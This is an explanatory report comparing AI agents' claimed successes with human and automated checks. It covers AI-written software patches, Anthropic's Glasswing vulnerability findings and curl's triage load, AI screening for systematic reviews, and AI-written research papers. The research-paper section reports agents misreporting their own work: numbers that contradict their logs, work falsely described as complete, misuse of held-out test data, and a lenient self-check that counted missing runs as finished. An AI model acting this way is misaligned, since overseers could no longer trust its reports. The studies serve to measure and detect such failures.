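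A maintainer can reject a patch for breaking a project's conventions even if the bug report never mentioned them. In the March study, maintainers rejected some patches only for code quality, including poor style and failure to follow the project's standards. They rejected others for more serious faults that would matter to any user, such as breaking other code or not fixing the problem. Style matters mainly to the people who maintain the code. METR published the reasons separately, so readers can apply their own standard.

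METR took several steps to keep the review from being too harsh. It told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write them. It also found no sign that the maintainers became stricter after seeing several attempts at the same issue. Finally, it tried an easier standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their automated test scores. Strictness over final details therefore explains some of the rejections, but not most of the gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results.

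The same objection does little to weaken the 2025 comparison. All 15 submissions had at least three of the five kinds of fault that METR looked for, so all would still have been unacceptable if the reviewers had ignored the missing tests.

One fair complaint is that the agents had only one attempt. Human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments, and the 47 human patches were the final versions. METR accepts this and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompts or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the style problems. The study measures how much of an agent's unrevised output a project could use, which is what matters when nobody reviews a reported success before counting it.

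Tests can also reject good patches. In a small side check, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the benchmark's tests and found a valid one for only one of 27 issues. METR did not choose those patches at random, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that false passes are a much bigger problem in this benchmark than missed successes.

The five models in the March study are now well out of date, and maintainers may like newer models' code better. But people's standards still seem higher than the benchmarks'. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

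## AI-found software flaws and the people who must confirm them

The maintainers in METR's study judged AI-written patches as part of a research project. Many maintainers also have to judge AI reports about flaws in their own code, and these reports keep coming even when no one has time to read them. The main public record of such reports comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give partner organisations access to its Claude Mythos models for finding vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, and publishes running totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report.

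### From a finding to a fix

A Claude model searches a project's code and lists every crash or suspected vulnerability. Anthropic calls these "candidates", but they roughly correspond to reported passes because the model has already selected them from everything it examined. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Some reports skip this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked to see everything. The maintainer decides whether the bug counts as a vulnerability in that project, how severe it is, whether to fix it and whether to publish a security advisory.

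Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on its dashboard for 2 November:

| Step | Who decides | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaw found | Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | Outside firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | Anthropic and the firms | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | Anthropic, sometimes at a maintainer's request | 3,225 |
| Answered | Maintainers | 3,635 |
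| Fixed | Maintainers | 629 |

Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

### What the reviewers confirmed

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In a smaller test, described in Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers checked 97 findings, all rated high or critical. One was invalid and 11 duplicated known issues or other findings, so 99% were real but only 88% were worth reporting.

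Reviewers agreed with the model much less often about severity than about whether a flaw was real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, covers 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 as high or critical, which is 62% of all the findings and 69% of the real ones.

Maintainers seem to be stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers must have downgraded at least 40% of them. Most maintainer ratings come with a published advisory, so these flaws may not be typical.

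None of these rates can safely be applied to the other 31,590 findings, because Anthropic sends findings rated high or critical for review first, and in May those made up only 27% of the total. If half of the unreviewed findings are real, the overall share is 57%, not 94%. A random sample of the unreviewed findings would give a much better estimate.

Anthropic's own projection in May was narrower. It applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. That is reasonable if the reviewed findings resembled the others with the same rating, but Anthropic does not say that they were chosen at random.

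### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

VulnCheck, the security firm where Garrity works, published a critical review of the ledger in November. The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), points out that Anthropic had marked only 217 flaws as fixed, about 0.6% of its 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Besides the 217 fixed flaws, Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193. It had marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

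Anthropic sent more than 3,000 reports without the outside check, so Poireault can't be right to describe all 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated.

The 0.6% figure is also a misleading measure of quality, because most of the 37,966 findings had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard, notes that Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched, but only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, based on the dashboard's figures.

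The choice of count affects the trend even more. VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes between early September and November. The dashboard's total, which was 421 when Garrity checked it in September, had since risen by 208. The ledger's "fixed" status is evidently a poor guide to how quickly maintainers are working.

An unfixed report doesn't count as a false pass, because the maintainer may not have read it yet, may be working on a fix, or may accept that the bug is real but think it too unlikely to cause harm. More than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers were probably still within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw. A fix doesn't prove that a report described a vulnerability, since maintainers also fix harmless bugs.

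Nobody can calculate precision from the ledger, because it leaves out the findings that reviewers rejected. A withdrawn entry does not necessarily mean the finding was false, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one. The ledger is more useful for checking that Anthropic has not rewritten its claims. Each entry contains a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the finding's details, including Claude's original severity rating. Once Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

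VulnCheck also questions how the confirmation rate could rise from 91.4% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The definition mostly explains this, because a duplicate of a real bug still counts as real. The complaint is fairer as a warning that readers could easily mistake 94.2% for the share of reports that are useful to a maintainer.

Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but it addresses some of the criticism on its dashboard. It calls the confirmation rate only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches are slow to appear. It also says it lowered three of its November totals after finding that many of its reports were duplicates.

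### Forty-five reports to curl

curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. In September 2025 it was receiving three or four security reports a week. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes as its lead developer that assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. By late October 2026 about ten new reports were arriving each day, and Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week*, of 24 October, describes spending most of a week sorting, answering and fixing them.

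AI bug reports have improved a great deal. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, told Pogorelec that reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better. In July, a maintainer wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that invented bugs were becoming less common, but that most of the real ones were not vulnerabilities an attacker would use in practice.

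curl's experience with Anthropic's OSS Scanner fits that description. The scanner sends findings straight to projects that have asked for them, without human review. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the others low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not even bugs, and one report was so wrong that its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

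The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for real problems of any kind. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. VulnCheck had cited an interim count in which curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports. That count measured how often curl disagreed with the vulnerability label, not how often the scanner reported a problem that did not exist.

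The reports still took a lot of work. Stenberg submitted them to the project's public tracker over several days to soften the impact on the team, and he found them far too long. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting after two weeks.

Ignoring such reports would be risky because some describe serious flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one rated high severity. The curl project had given that rating only twice since 2021.

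### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose a project has 20 hours a week for assessing reports and each takes one hour, so it can assess 20 a week. In the simplest queueing model, with reports arriving at random and assessment times varying, the average time from a report's arrival to its verdict is

T = 1 / (m − a)

where m is the number of reports that the project can assess per week and a is the number that arrive, as long as a is smaller than m.

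| Reports arriving per week | Share of capacity | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (curl's rate in September 2025) | 18% | 0.4 days |
| 10 | 50% | 0.7 days |
| 18 | 90% | 3.5 days |
| 19.5 | 98% | 2 weeks |
| 70 (curl's rate in late October 2026) | 350% | no stable average |

Delays are short until arrivals approach 20 reports a week, the most that the project's people can confirm, and then they grow quickly. Beyond that point, a better scanner only lengthens the queue. At 70 reports a week, the backlog grows by 50 every week. After eight weeks it contains 400 reports, which would take another 20 weeks to clear even if no more arrived.

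Glasswing's totals show a similar imbalance. According to dashboard figures quoted on the Openwall (2026) list, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. From then until 2 November, the totals rose by an average of about 149 reports and 23 patches a week, and the number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers have assessed more reports than the patch counts indicate.

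Anthropic's own reviews are also falling behind its findings. In October, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 findings and about 6,000 reviews in total. By early November, there were almost 9,000 more findings but only about 400 more reviews. Finding candidates had become much faster than confirming them, as with the novelty checks on Aletheia's proofs.

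### Automatic reproduction

One remedy is to have software run each report's demonstration and reject the report if the problem does not appear. This would have removed few of curl's 45 reports, because they already came with demonstrations and only four failed to describe a real problem. In the queue example, removing the same share would reduce 70 reports a week to about 64, still more than three times what the project can assess.

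Reproduction could help more by making each assessment faster. Arapov says that an engineer can verify a report right away if it includes a working demonstration. If that cut the average assessment from an hour to 15 minutes, the project could handle 80 reports a week, enough to keep up with all 70. But a demonstration doesn't show whether the bug matters in practice, which was the main point of disagreement at curl.

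### Ranking by severity

Assessing the most severe reports first leaves the workload unchanged but gets serious flaws to a person sooner. If seven of the 70 reports are labelled high or critical, the project can assess all of them and still has time for 13 others. The backlog still grows by 50 a week, but it contains only lower-rated reports.

This works only if the ratings are reasonably accurate. When a model rates too many flaws as severe, as Claude apparently does, the top group fills with minor ones. Underrating is more dangerous because a serious flaw could wait indefinitely. The published comparisons don't show how often that happens. Broad labels also do little to order a batch like curl's, where 44 of the 45 reports had the same rating.

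curl sorts reports by severity in a different way. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that since 26 October people have had to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of past submissions were below high severity, so the change opens most of the work to volunteers. The cost is that potential attackers can read about minor flaws before there is a fix.

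### Making the finder prove the flaw

The third remedy is to require whoever runs the scanner to confirm each flaw before reporting it. Sending a report currently takes little effort. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that many people who submit reports now lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' follow-up questions.

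A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). Seven researchers confirmed the problems by hand and worked out solutions, spending about two days on each project, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99.

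That is a much higher rate than Glasswing's 12%, but the comparison does not fairly test the effect of checking findings before reporting them. The pilot was small, its reports came with suggested fixes, and all six projects had received support from a GitHub security fund. KIberblick's publisher, which checks every finding from its own AI scanner before reporting it, says projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. It attributes the difference to checking, though it has an interest in that conclusion.

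In the queue example, if only 11% of the 70 reports describe vulnerabilities and the finder removes the rest, the project receives about eight a week and can easily assess them. But someone still has to assess all 70. A large company can pay for that more easily than volunteers can, but even Anthropic, with six outside firms, has reviewed only 17% of its findings.

Maintainers may also disagree with the finder's verdict. Garrity recounts an earlier case in which Mythos reported five flaws in curl. KIberblick notes that these were supposedly "confirmed", but after hours of checking, the curl team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and it was of low severity. The project's developers are usually better placed than an outside firm to decide whether a bug matters, even when the firm can establish that it exists.

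Requiring a fix along with proof of a flaw can create more work for maintainers if an AI model writes the fix. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models patch six complex vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw fully without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a maintainer would have to check the patch as carefully as the report.

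## Agents that screen papers for systematic reviews

A bad security report takes up a few hours of a maintainer's time. For the team behind a systematic review, a missed success is a bigger concern than a false one, because nobody normally rechecks a paper that the screeners have rejected.

A systematic review tries to find all the research on a question and combine the results, often to guide medical treatment or drug regulation. The team starts with a broad database search, which can return tens of thousands of records. In title and abstract screening, reviewers discard the records that clearly don't meet the eligibility criteria. In full-text review, they read the remaining papers and apply the criteria in detail. In data extraction, they copy out the numbers for the analysis, such as the average result and the number of participants in each group.

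If a reviewer wrongly keeps an abstract, someone wastes time reading the paper before rejecting it, but wrongly discarding one leaves out the study and may change the review's conclusion.

### How often people miss studies

The usual standard is for two people to screen every record independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) trace this rule to the guidelines of Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews, and several other bodies (*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*). Screening alone is riskier, and single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies in a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, which Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) cite in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*.

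Pairs of people miss studies too. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (2025) compares them with otto-SR, a system of AI agents that its own developers tested. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 98 colorectal cancer trials. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) uses 800 abstracts from Cochrane reviews.

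| Test | Eligible studies that people found | Eligible studies that AI found |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 82% (two screeners) | 97% |
| Colorectal cancer trials | 85% (two screeners) | 86–96%, with a person settling disputed cases |
| Cochrane abstracts | 78% (best human result) | up to 100% |

The rows are not comparable because the tests used different studies and different ways of deciding the right answer. Ren and colleagues also measured the human pair only once, on 25 eligible trials, so each trial accounts for four percentage points.

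Some human error occurs because people interpret the criteria differently. Covidence, which sells software for running reviews, says that human screeners agree on only around 80% of decisions. In a review by Hilkenmeier and colleagues, three people screened the same 249 abstracts. Their agreement scored 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They discussed the disputed cases, refined the criteria and reached 0.82 on the next 222 abstracts.

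### AutoAnalysis and its audits

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gave nearly the whole process to agents. AutoAnalysis is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments statistically, and it asks whether people and AI perform better together or alone. It finds new papers by following citations to and from those it has already included, and it reruns on a schedule. The October 2026 version went through these stages:

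| Stage | Model | In | Out | Result of the AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract screening | GPT-6.1 Sol | 15,495 records | 2,403 records | Agreed on 27 of 30 |
| Full-text review | GPT-6 Astra | 2,403 records | 420 papers | Agreed on 25 of 30 |
| Data extraction | GPT-6 Astra | 420 papers | 1,955 effect sizes | No incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers |

An effect size here is the difference in performance between two groups, converted to a common scale.

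After finalising the pipeline, Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand. They call this a sanity check, not a formal reliability study, and they don't report how often they agreed with the agents. The figures in the last column come from a separate agent built on Claude Fable 5.1, which drew its own random samples.

The three screening disagreements were borderline decisions about eligibility. The auditor agreed with the original decision whenever it had the full text. The five full-text disagreements were cases where it couldn't get the paper, so they don't show whether the original decision was right.

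The extraction result is the most reassuring, since anyone with the paper can check whether a number matches. But the agent also records whether a higher score is better or worse, which the reported audit result doesn't cover, and a mistake there would reverse an effect.

The agreement rates are much less informative about missed studies. The screening agent rejected 84% of the records, so an auditor that rejected everything would agree with it about 84% of the time. At full-text review, that auditor would agree about 83% of the time, the same as the real auditor.

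If the screening agent had wrongly rejected 100 eligible papers, the review would contain only about 81% of the eligible papers its search retrieved, but a random sample of 30 from the 15,495 decisions would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. Missing one paper can also lead the agent to miss others, because it follows citations only from papers it has included.

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits that measure missed inclusions. Their worry is reasonable, since the frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' tests were often wrong on the same items.

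The main findings would probably hold even with a fair number of errors. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The same three researchers had found this pattern in a conventional meta-analysis in 2024, using almost entirely different studies, and it persisted when they removed outlying experiments from the new one. One missed paper is unlikely to matter much among 420, but it could matter a great deal in a medical review that combines a dozen trials.

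### Sending only the disagreements to people

In July 2026, Ren and colleagues published a screening system that gives people a fixed role. In its main test, five copies of one model each label a clinical trial "yes", "no" or "maybe". To make the copies less alike, they are given different instructions, such as to act as a strict regulator or a permissive clinician. If they disagree, an inspector agent asks them follow-up questions, and they can revise their answers in up to three rounds. A unanimous "yes" or "no" is final, and a person decides everything else.

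Having people read only the records on which the agents disagree can use their time very efficiently. When Ren and colleagues used a version of the system to repeat a published review of colorectal cancer treatments, the agents agreed on 1,684 of 1,784 records and included only 14 of those. Two people then read the other 100 and found 24 eligible trials. The process recovered all 22 of the original review's trials that were in the registry, one of them through a web search, and added 17 that the original review had not included.

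The rule fails when every agent makes the same mistake, because the system treats a unanimous error as settled and no person sees it. Ren and colleagues warn that similar agents can reinforce one another's mistakes. Their largest test shows how many errors get through. Three reviewers who had not seen the agents' answers identified 213 eligible trials among more than 2,200 lung cancer trials, and the team ran the system 30 times with each of three inexpensive models. These are the averages after a person had settled every disputed trial:

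| Model behind the agents | Trials sent to a person | Eligible trials found | Precision of the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150 | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 99.5% | about 78% |
| A customised Gemma 4 | 25 | 97.4% | about 78% |

(The two 78% figures follow from the other published rates.)

With DeepSeek, the process still missed about 16 eligible trials. The agents had unanimously rejected all 16, unless the person who settled the disputes made mistakes. The Gemini agents rarely disagreed and missed almost nothing, but about 60 of the roughly 270 trials on the final list were ineligible. Rare disagreement between agents is therefore not evidence of accuracy. In this test, the model that sent the most trials to a person had the fewest errors in the end.

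With DeepSeek, the system found 93% of the eligible trials when that person settled the disputes. It would have found about 79% if a majority vote had settled them and the person had decided only the cases where the result was "maybe".

Using different models should make shared errors less common than giving one model several personas. Hilkenmeier and colleagues tested this on six sets of abstracts, accepting a decision only if three models agreed. The models agreed on 57% to 85% of the records, depending on the set. Among those records, the models found 85% to 100% of the relevant ones. In the team's own review, the method reduced human decisions from 5,028 to 1,458. The models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

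The same paper proposes a way to test early whether the method suits a particular review. People screen 10–20% of the records, and the team abandons the method if the models' unanimous decisions don't match the human decisions closely enough. The suggested thresholds are 0.8 for Krippendorff's alpha and 0.9 for F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

Those thresholds work badly on the paper's own data. A team applying them would have rejected the method on one of the six sets, where the models kept too many irrelevant abstracts but missed no relevant ones, and accepted it on the two sets with the lowest recall, 85% and 88%. Hilkenmeier and colleagues let teams choose other measures, and a team that cares most about missed studies should set a separate minimum for recall.

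### The exclusion tool that Covidence withheld

Covidence has published an account of a tool it built but decided not to release. A language model read a review's eligibility criteria and removed clearly irrelevant records before any person saw them. Reviewers could inspect and reverse the exclusions, but the company did not want to make them check every one, since that would only replace one kind of work with another.

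In development, the tool kept 98.6% of relevant studies and was expected to reduce screening work by about 18%. When outside users tried it, average recall was 98%, but in some reviews it fell as low as 66%. Covidence could not predict which reviews would be affected, because performance depended heavily on how people wrote their criteria.

A high average can hide a poor result in one review. If a tool finds 99.7% of the relevant studies in 19 reviews and 66% in a twentieth, its average is still 98%. The team running the twentieth review would lose about a third of its evidence and have no reason to suspect it.

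This is the vendor's own account, and it presents the company as careful. It doesn't say how many reviews were included or how many had low recall. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's failures, and other tests show similar variation. In *High-performance automated abstract screening*, the best combinations of model and prompt found between 76% and 100% of eligible studies in nearly 120,000 real search results. Precision fell from as high as 93% on a balanced set of 800 abstracts to below 10% on the real results, where eligible studies were rare. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026) reports that abstract-screening recall across five reviews ranged from 90% to 100% for Llama 3.1 but from 77% to 89% for Qwen 2.5.

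Covidence instead released a classifier that only flags possible randomised controlled trials. Independent evaluators had measured its recall at over 99%, and the definition of a randomised controlled trial doesn't change from one review to the next. The company offers it only for medical and health reviews, the field its training data came from.

### When the guidance lets people stop screening

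Cochrane and three other organisations that produce systematic reviews set out a joint policy in the position statement by Flemyng and colleagues. Researchers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and they must report its use and keep human oversight. The policy does not require a person to read every record.

The more detailed RAISE guidance sorts AI uses into categories. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and Lenkewitz) puts any use of AI in screening or data extraction under "requires validation within the review". According to Cochrane, this means that a team may use the output if it has tested the tool on that review and found its performance adequate, for example comparable to human performance. A tool that passes could make the screening decisions itself, if it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. For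 tools based on language models, *Right tool, right job* (Flemyng) gives the alternative of having people verify the output.

A team can drop full human screening only after running a test on its own records. A good average from a vendor isn't enough, which makes sense given what happened to Covidence's tool.

Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, say there is no consensus on what level of performance or confidence a team needs. They also advise keeping the records used to develop a prompt separate from those used to evaluate it. Hilkenmeier and colleagues tried 22 versions of their prompt on the same 471 records that they then used to decide whether to proceed, which probably made the models look better than they were. This seems to have done little harm, since one reviewer later screened the 1,647 new records on which the models agreed and found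 only one relevant study that the models had missed.

Cochrane chose two commercial AI tools for its own trial, which will cover about 15 review updates, and planned to publish results in late 2026. It will stop using a screening tool if the tool finds fewer than 80% of eligible studies, or if the 95% confidence interval for that percentage lies entirely below 95%. The human pairs that found 82% and 85% would pass the first test but might well fail the second.

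### What a person still adds

Having two people screen every record is hard to justify once a team has shown that an agent does at least as well on the team's own review. At a minute per abstract, two people would need more than 500 hours between them to screen AutoAnalysis's 15,495 records, and every update would add more. They would probably also miss many studies.

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) conclude in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* that people must still review every abstract. They had GPT-5 and a specialised screening program rank abstracts from Cochrane reviews, and some studies that the reviews had included were not ranked highly. This is a good reason not to stop reading partway down an AI's ranking, but it doesn't show that people would do better. The researchers treated the Cochrane teams' own choices as the right answers, so a study that those teams overlooked could not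 count against them. otto-SR's developers report that it found a median of two eligible studies per Cochrane review that the original teams had probably missed.

People are still needed to decide what the criteria mean. The three reviewers who began with an agreement of 0.48 had to work out what they were looking for before anyone could judge whether a model had found it. People also settle the disputed records, which included most of the eligible trials in the colorectal cancer review. They also need to check a sample of the records that the agents unanimously rejected, because neither the disputed records nor a tool's past average would show that a review was missing a third of its studies.

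A person and an agent can also serve as the two screeners, as Flemyng and colleagues suggest for rapid reviews that would otherwise have a single screener. If the person misses 13% of relevant studies, the agent misses 5%, and their errors are unrelated, keeping every record that either selects would miss fewer than 1%. The real figure would be higher because some studies are hard for both. This approach also sends more irrelevant papers to full-text review, and one person must still read every abstract.

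Letting the person overrule the agent on every record is riskier, because a person who wrongly rejects a study overturns the agent's correct decision to include it. In AutoAnalysis, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but did relatively better when the two divided the work. That is only a correlation across very different experiments, few of which resemble paper screening, but it favours giving people the criteria, the disputed records and a sample of the rejections over having them repeat the agent's whole job.

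## AI-written research papers and the automated verifiers that check them

Most papers in a systematic review have human authors, but AI agents now also run experiments and write papers. Each of these papers reports several successes at once, claiming that certain experiments ran, that they produced certain numbers, and that the numbers support a conclusion. Checking one properly can take an expert days, so researchers have begun to test whether other AI systems can do it.

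### Three gates for 135 papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 research directions that they believed were unpublished and would merit publication if done well. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents each wrote a separate paper on every direction, 135 in total. The agents had the original papers, code and data, ample computing power and no time limit.

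An open problem has no reference answer, so the team graded the papers against conditions that the scientists set in advance. Each scientist described what a successful follow-up would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned the descriptions into task instructions and lists of grading questions, and the scientists corrected these drafts with 112 edits. The agents saw all the conditions before they started. GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper four times, along with its code and logs, and an item counted as passed only if it passed at least three of the four times.

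The questions form three gates, which the team scored separately:

| Gate | What it requires | Papers that passed every item | Papers that passed at least 90% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Claims match the code and logs, and nothing is invented | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | All the required files and records are present | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | The work meets the scientist's conditions for success | 0 | 12 |

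GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity gate, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. Of the 114 that failed, 90 did not match their code or protocol, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely described work as completed. In 23 cases, the agent had used data during development that it was supposed to reserve for the final test. The average failing paper had faults in 2.7 of the seven fault categories.

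A single wrong item fails a paper on a gate. This severe rule explains some of the better agents' failures. Under the 90% rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would have had nine passes on integrity instead of four. But none of the other six agents had a paper that reached 90%, and on average they passed only 54% to 67% of the integrity items.

The verdicts also depend on an AI judge. To test it, Lee and colleagues asked scientists to comment on anonymised AI-written follow-ups to the scientists' own papers, then compared those comments with the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal and 83% of those on major weaknesses that its questions covered, but only 64% of those on scientific quality and impact.

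This is good evidence that the papers fell short of what the scientists wanted, but weaker evidence for the count of 114, because the team did not ask the scientists whether each paper matched its code. In a separate test on 52 submissions, the judge's four integrity verdicts disagreed for about one in seven. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own papers, which scored best, and the scientists' sample included none of them.

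### Faults that a manuscript does not show

In each of the three most common integrity faults, the manuscript does not match something outside it. A reader who has only the manuscript sees a competent description of an experiment and cannot tell that the code does something else.

In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished. The program took its list of runs from the same script, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned runs had never started. Even someone with the code could have noticed this only by comparing the code with the original plan. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions by hand and found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of them.

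In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI auditor benefits from seeing a research agent's full records. They took 50 claims that their agent had made about classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The auditor, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried to find the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the agent's report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667.

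People also need more than the paper to find errors. In a second experiment, eight reviewers each had an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and its code, and only one of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the agent's full records and an audit agent that could search them and answer questions, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the records. The unmatched findings may also include real errors that nobody planted. Still, the reviewers with only the paper and code did so badly that they make a poor standard for judging automated verifiers.

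### Agents' reviews of their own papers

An agent can also review its own work before submitting it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared such self-reviews with expert reviews. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

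The agents' own reviews were also negative. Each agent could call on a helper that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and this helper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised many of the experts' main objections. One expert said that the personality traits in a study of language models looked hand-picked, and the helper agreed, calling them "the friendliest possible case". In the other paper, the agent had tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and concluded that no method of that kind would work. Both the expert and the helper said that it had tried too few to establish this.

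The agents had little sense of which objections mattered, and gave similar weight to the fatal problems and the many minor ones listed in the reviews. They responded to doubts about the basic design by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed better experiments. Both agents also cited a favourable review that the most lenient of three outside AI tools gave an early draft, although the other two tools were much more critical.

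These results don't show how accurate the self-reviews were. Both papers were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

These two projects look more honest than the papers in *Into the Unknown*. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, whereas all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's papers failed the integrity gate. This is probably partly because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more attractive, while the integrity gate also catches contradictions that benefit nobody.

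### How recall reached 99%

The best evidence that AI systems could take over the checking comes from economics. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far more than its researchers could have people review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) therefore introduces CRED, a catalogue of the errors such papers can contain, and a benchmark that measures how many of them an automated verifier finds.

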